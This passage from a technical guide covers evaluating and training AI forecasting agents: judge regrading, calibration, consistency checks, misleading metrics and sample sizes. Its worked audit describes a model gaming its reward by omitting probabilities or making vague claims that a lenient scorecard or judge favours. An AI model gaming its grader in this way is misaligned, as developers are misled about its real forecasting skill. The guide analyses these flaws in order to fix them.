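If a judge graded the answers, the developer should have other judges regrade a sample under stricter instructions. Wang and colleagues' regrading, described earlier, roughly halved one model's average score. The new judges should come from a different model family and shouldn't be given the agent's stated confidence or reasoning, since either could make a weak claim look convincing. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* goes further by withholding the entire forecast from the system that decides whether an event happened, which is possible only when someone other than the forecaster has set the question.

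Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy, its agreement with people and its consistency with itself. A developer can check self-consistency by submitting the same answers twice. The sample should include plenty of vague answers, some of them planted, because a random sample may contain very few. Even if the judge rejects all of 100 planted answers, its true acceptance rate for vague answers could be as high as 3 per cent. On very hard questions, a slightly higher rate is enough for a model to score better by being vague.

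A reliability diagram, which plots the groups used to measure calibration, then shows whether the probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. If events given 90 per cent happen less often than that, and events given 10 per cent happen more often, the probabilities are too extreme. The opposite pattern suggests hedging. The diagram needs a histogram of the forecasts beside it to show whether the model always gives the base rate. Results for small groups vary a lot by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 50 forecasts of 20 per cent, the share of those events that happen will usually be between 9 and 31 per cent.

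If an agent searches for evidence, its developer may also want to know whether training improved its searching or its forecasting. Ye and colleagues saved the articles that their agent found before and after training, then had four models forecast from each set without searching. All four models' Brier scores were better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. With no articles, it was better by 0.035. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and part of that came from better default guesses.

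### Logical consistency

Some errors are visible before the outcome is known. If a model gives each party in a two-party election a 60 per cent chance of winning, at least one forecast is wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* turns this into a test. A language model takes ordinary forecasting questions and writes logically related ones, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. Another model call rejects sets of questions that don't have the intended relation. The forecaster answers each question separately, and software compares the probabilities using ten rules.

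To measure the size of a violation, the test imagines a trader who bets against the forecaster's probabilities, and calculates the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, this profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when the probabilities a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent give a profit of about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent also add up to ten points away from 100, but they give a profit of 0.057, because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 100 per cent.

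The next table shows four of the checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, on questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns show how strongly violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the models tested.

| Check | o1-mini failed | Correlation on site questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
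| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The check with conditional probabilities is the most useful of these. The negation check is less reliable, since on news questions the models that did worse on it tended to forecast slightly better. These correlations come from a small set of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

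Newer or easier tests can give much better results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks that compare the possible outcomes of a single event. Comparing answers to separately asked questions is probably a harder test, and some of the failures on it may be random variation between answers. Asking the same question twice would show how much the answers vary.

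Consistency is a poor reward, however. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, although it fails the one in the table's last row. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts did better on those checks but did not reliably do better on others or become more accurate. An overconfident model can also pass, since forecasts of 99 per cent for an event and 1 per cent for its opposite are consistent. The test is most valuable for long-range questions, where no other test is available yet. The researchers published 3,000 checks on events due by 2028.

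### Metrics that mislead

Each of the usual measures can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5 per cent to each of the others. The better-informed forecaster has a worse calibration error, about 0.01 compared with 0, but a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

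The average Brier score has a different weakness, which is that it can hide skill on rare events. Suppose half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives every toss-up 50 per cent scores 0.125. One who gives every rare event 5 per cent but improves the average score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 scores 0.099, which is better because lower scores are better. A developer who cares about rare events should report the score on them separately.

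When some outcomes in the data are wrong, the log score can favour cautious forecasts. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of outcomes are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly, a forecaster does better by keeping its forecasts between about 9 and 91 per cent. They recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

All three can look too good if information from the future leaks into the test. Restricting a search engine by date doesn't fully prevent this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, a connection that became strong only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A closed archive of dated news articles is safer, though a ranking system trained on later text can still favour articles that turned out to matter.

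### How many questions are enough

Small differences between forecasters need a surprisingly large test. For each question, subtract one forecaster's Brier loss from the other's. If these differences have variance v and a true average of d, the number of independent questions needed is about

n = 6.2 × v/d²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of declaring an improvement when there is none. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if the event has probability q and the two forecasts are p and b, the variance is 4q(1 − q)(p − b)². For toss-ups on which the forecasts are 15 points apart, v is 0.0225. Detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 then takes about 1,400 questions:

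| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 |
| 0.005 | 5,600 |
| 0.002 | 35,000 |

The assumed variance is realistic. On the 965 test questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the log-trained model's improvement had a 95 per cent interval of 0.012 to 0.030, which implies a variance of 0.022. With that variance, confirming the difference of 0.002 between Afifi and colleagues' agent and Claude Opus 4.5 would take tens of thousands of questions.

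Both forecasters have to answer the same questions. If they answer different ones and each honestly says 30 per cent every time, the relevant variance is about 0.067, and the developer needs roughly 4,200 questions for each forecaster.

Several answers to one question, or forecasts for it on several dates, don't count as separate questions, because they share one outcome. Ye and colleagues had 797 forecasts but only 230 events, so they resampled whole events to calculate uncertainty. Their trained agent scored 0.626, with an uncertainty interval of 0.574 to 0.677.

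Different events can also share a cause. Many forecasts made in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A model that treated the right candidate's win as certain would have looked excellent on all of them. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each. Choosing the best of many models on one period is especially risky, since the model with the best score may just have been the luckiest.

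A large test can show that one trained model beats another, but to show that its grader was better, the developer also has to repeat the training with different random seeds. In the earlier comparison of log and Brier scores, the seed mattered more than the choice of reward.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants an agent that writes claims about its industry. The company's scorecard gives 3 points for a hit, 2 for a partial hit or a claim that is still "on track" after four months, and 0 for a miss. The reward is the average number of points per claim.

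The developer first works out the best response to the grading scheme. A definite claim about an event due within four months earns, on average, three times its probability of being right. A vague claim or one with a distant deadline earns 2 points. The agent should therefore make a definite claim only if it thinks the event's probability is below 33 or above 67 per cent. A definite claim about next week that is 98 per cent certain earns an average of 2.94 points, more than almost any other claim.

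The developer next tests the dummies on simulated events, half with a 30 per cent chance of happening and half with a 60 per cent chance. The developer also adds an informed forecaster who knows these chances and always claims the more likely outcome. The informed forecaster ranks below three of the dummies.

As a repair, the developer replaces the scorecard with fixed questions about past periods, asks for a probability and uses the negative Brier score as the reward. Answers without a probability get a loss of 0.25. The informed forecaster now reports 30 or 60 per cent and comes first:

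| Forecaster | Points on the old scorecard (higher is better) | Brier loss after the repair (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1.95 | 0.225 |
| Always uses the base rate of 45% | 1.65 | 0.248 |
| Always answers Yes | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Always vague, with no probability | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Only distant deadlines | 2.00 | Not possible |
| Only claims due next week | 2.94 | Not possible |

With the repair, the agent no longer learns which events are worth forecasting, so the company's analysts will have to choose the questions.

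The developer then trains a toy model on the same events with standard GRPO. The model ends up answering 1 per cent when the true probability is 30 per cent and 99 per cent when it is 60, with an average loss of 0.34. After the developer removes GRPO's division by the spread, the answers settle close to 30 and 60 per cent.

When training of the real model begins, the share of answers without a probability rises from 2 to 15 per cent. The untrained model is overconfident, so it loses 0.27 on average when it gives a probability, compared with 0.25 when it leaves one out. The developer didn't catch this in the dummy test because they had compared leaving out the probability only with the answers of an informed forecaster. The developer raises the loss for a missing probability to 1 and restarts the run.

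On 500 later questions, the trained model's Brier score is 0.012 better than the untrained model's. The per-question differences between their scores have a variance of 0.0225, which gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.001 to 0.025, so the improvement could still be luck. The developer waits for another 1,000 questions to resolve. Across all 1,500, the difference is still 0.012, and the interval is 0.004 to 0.020.
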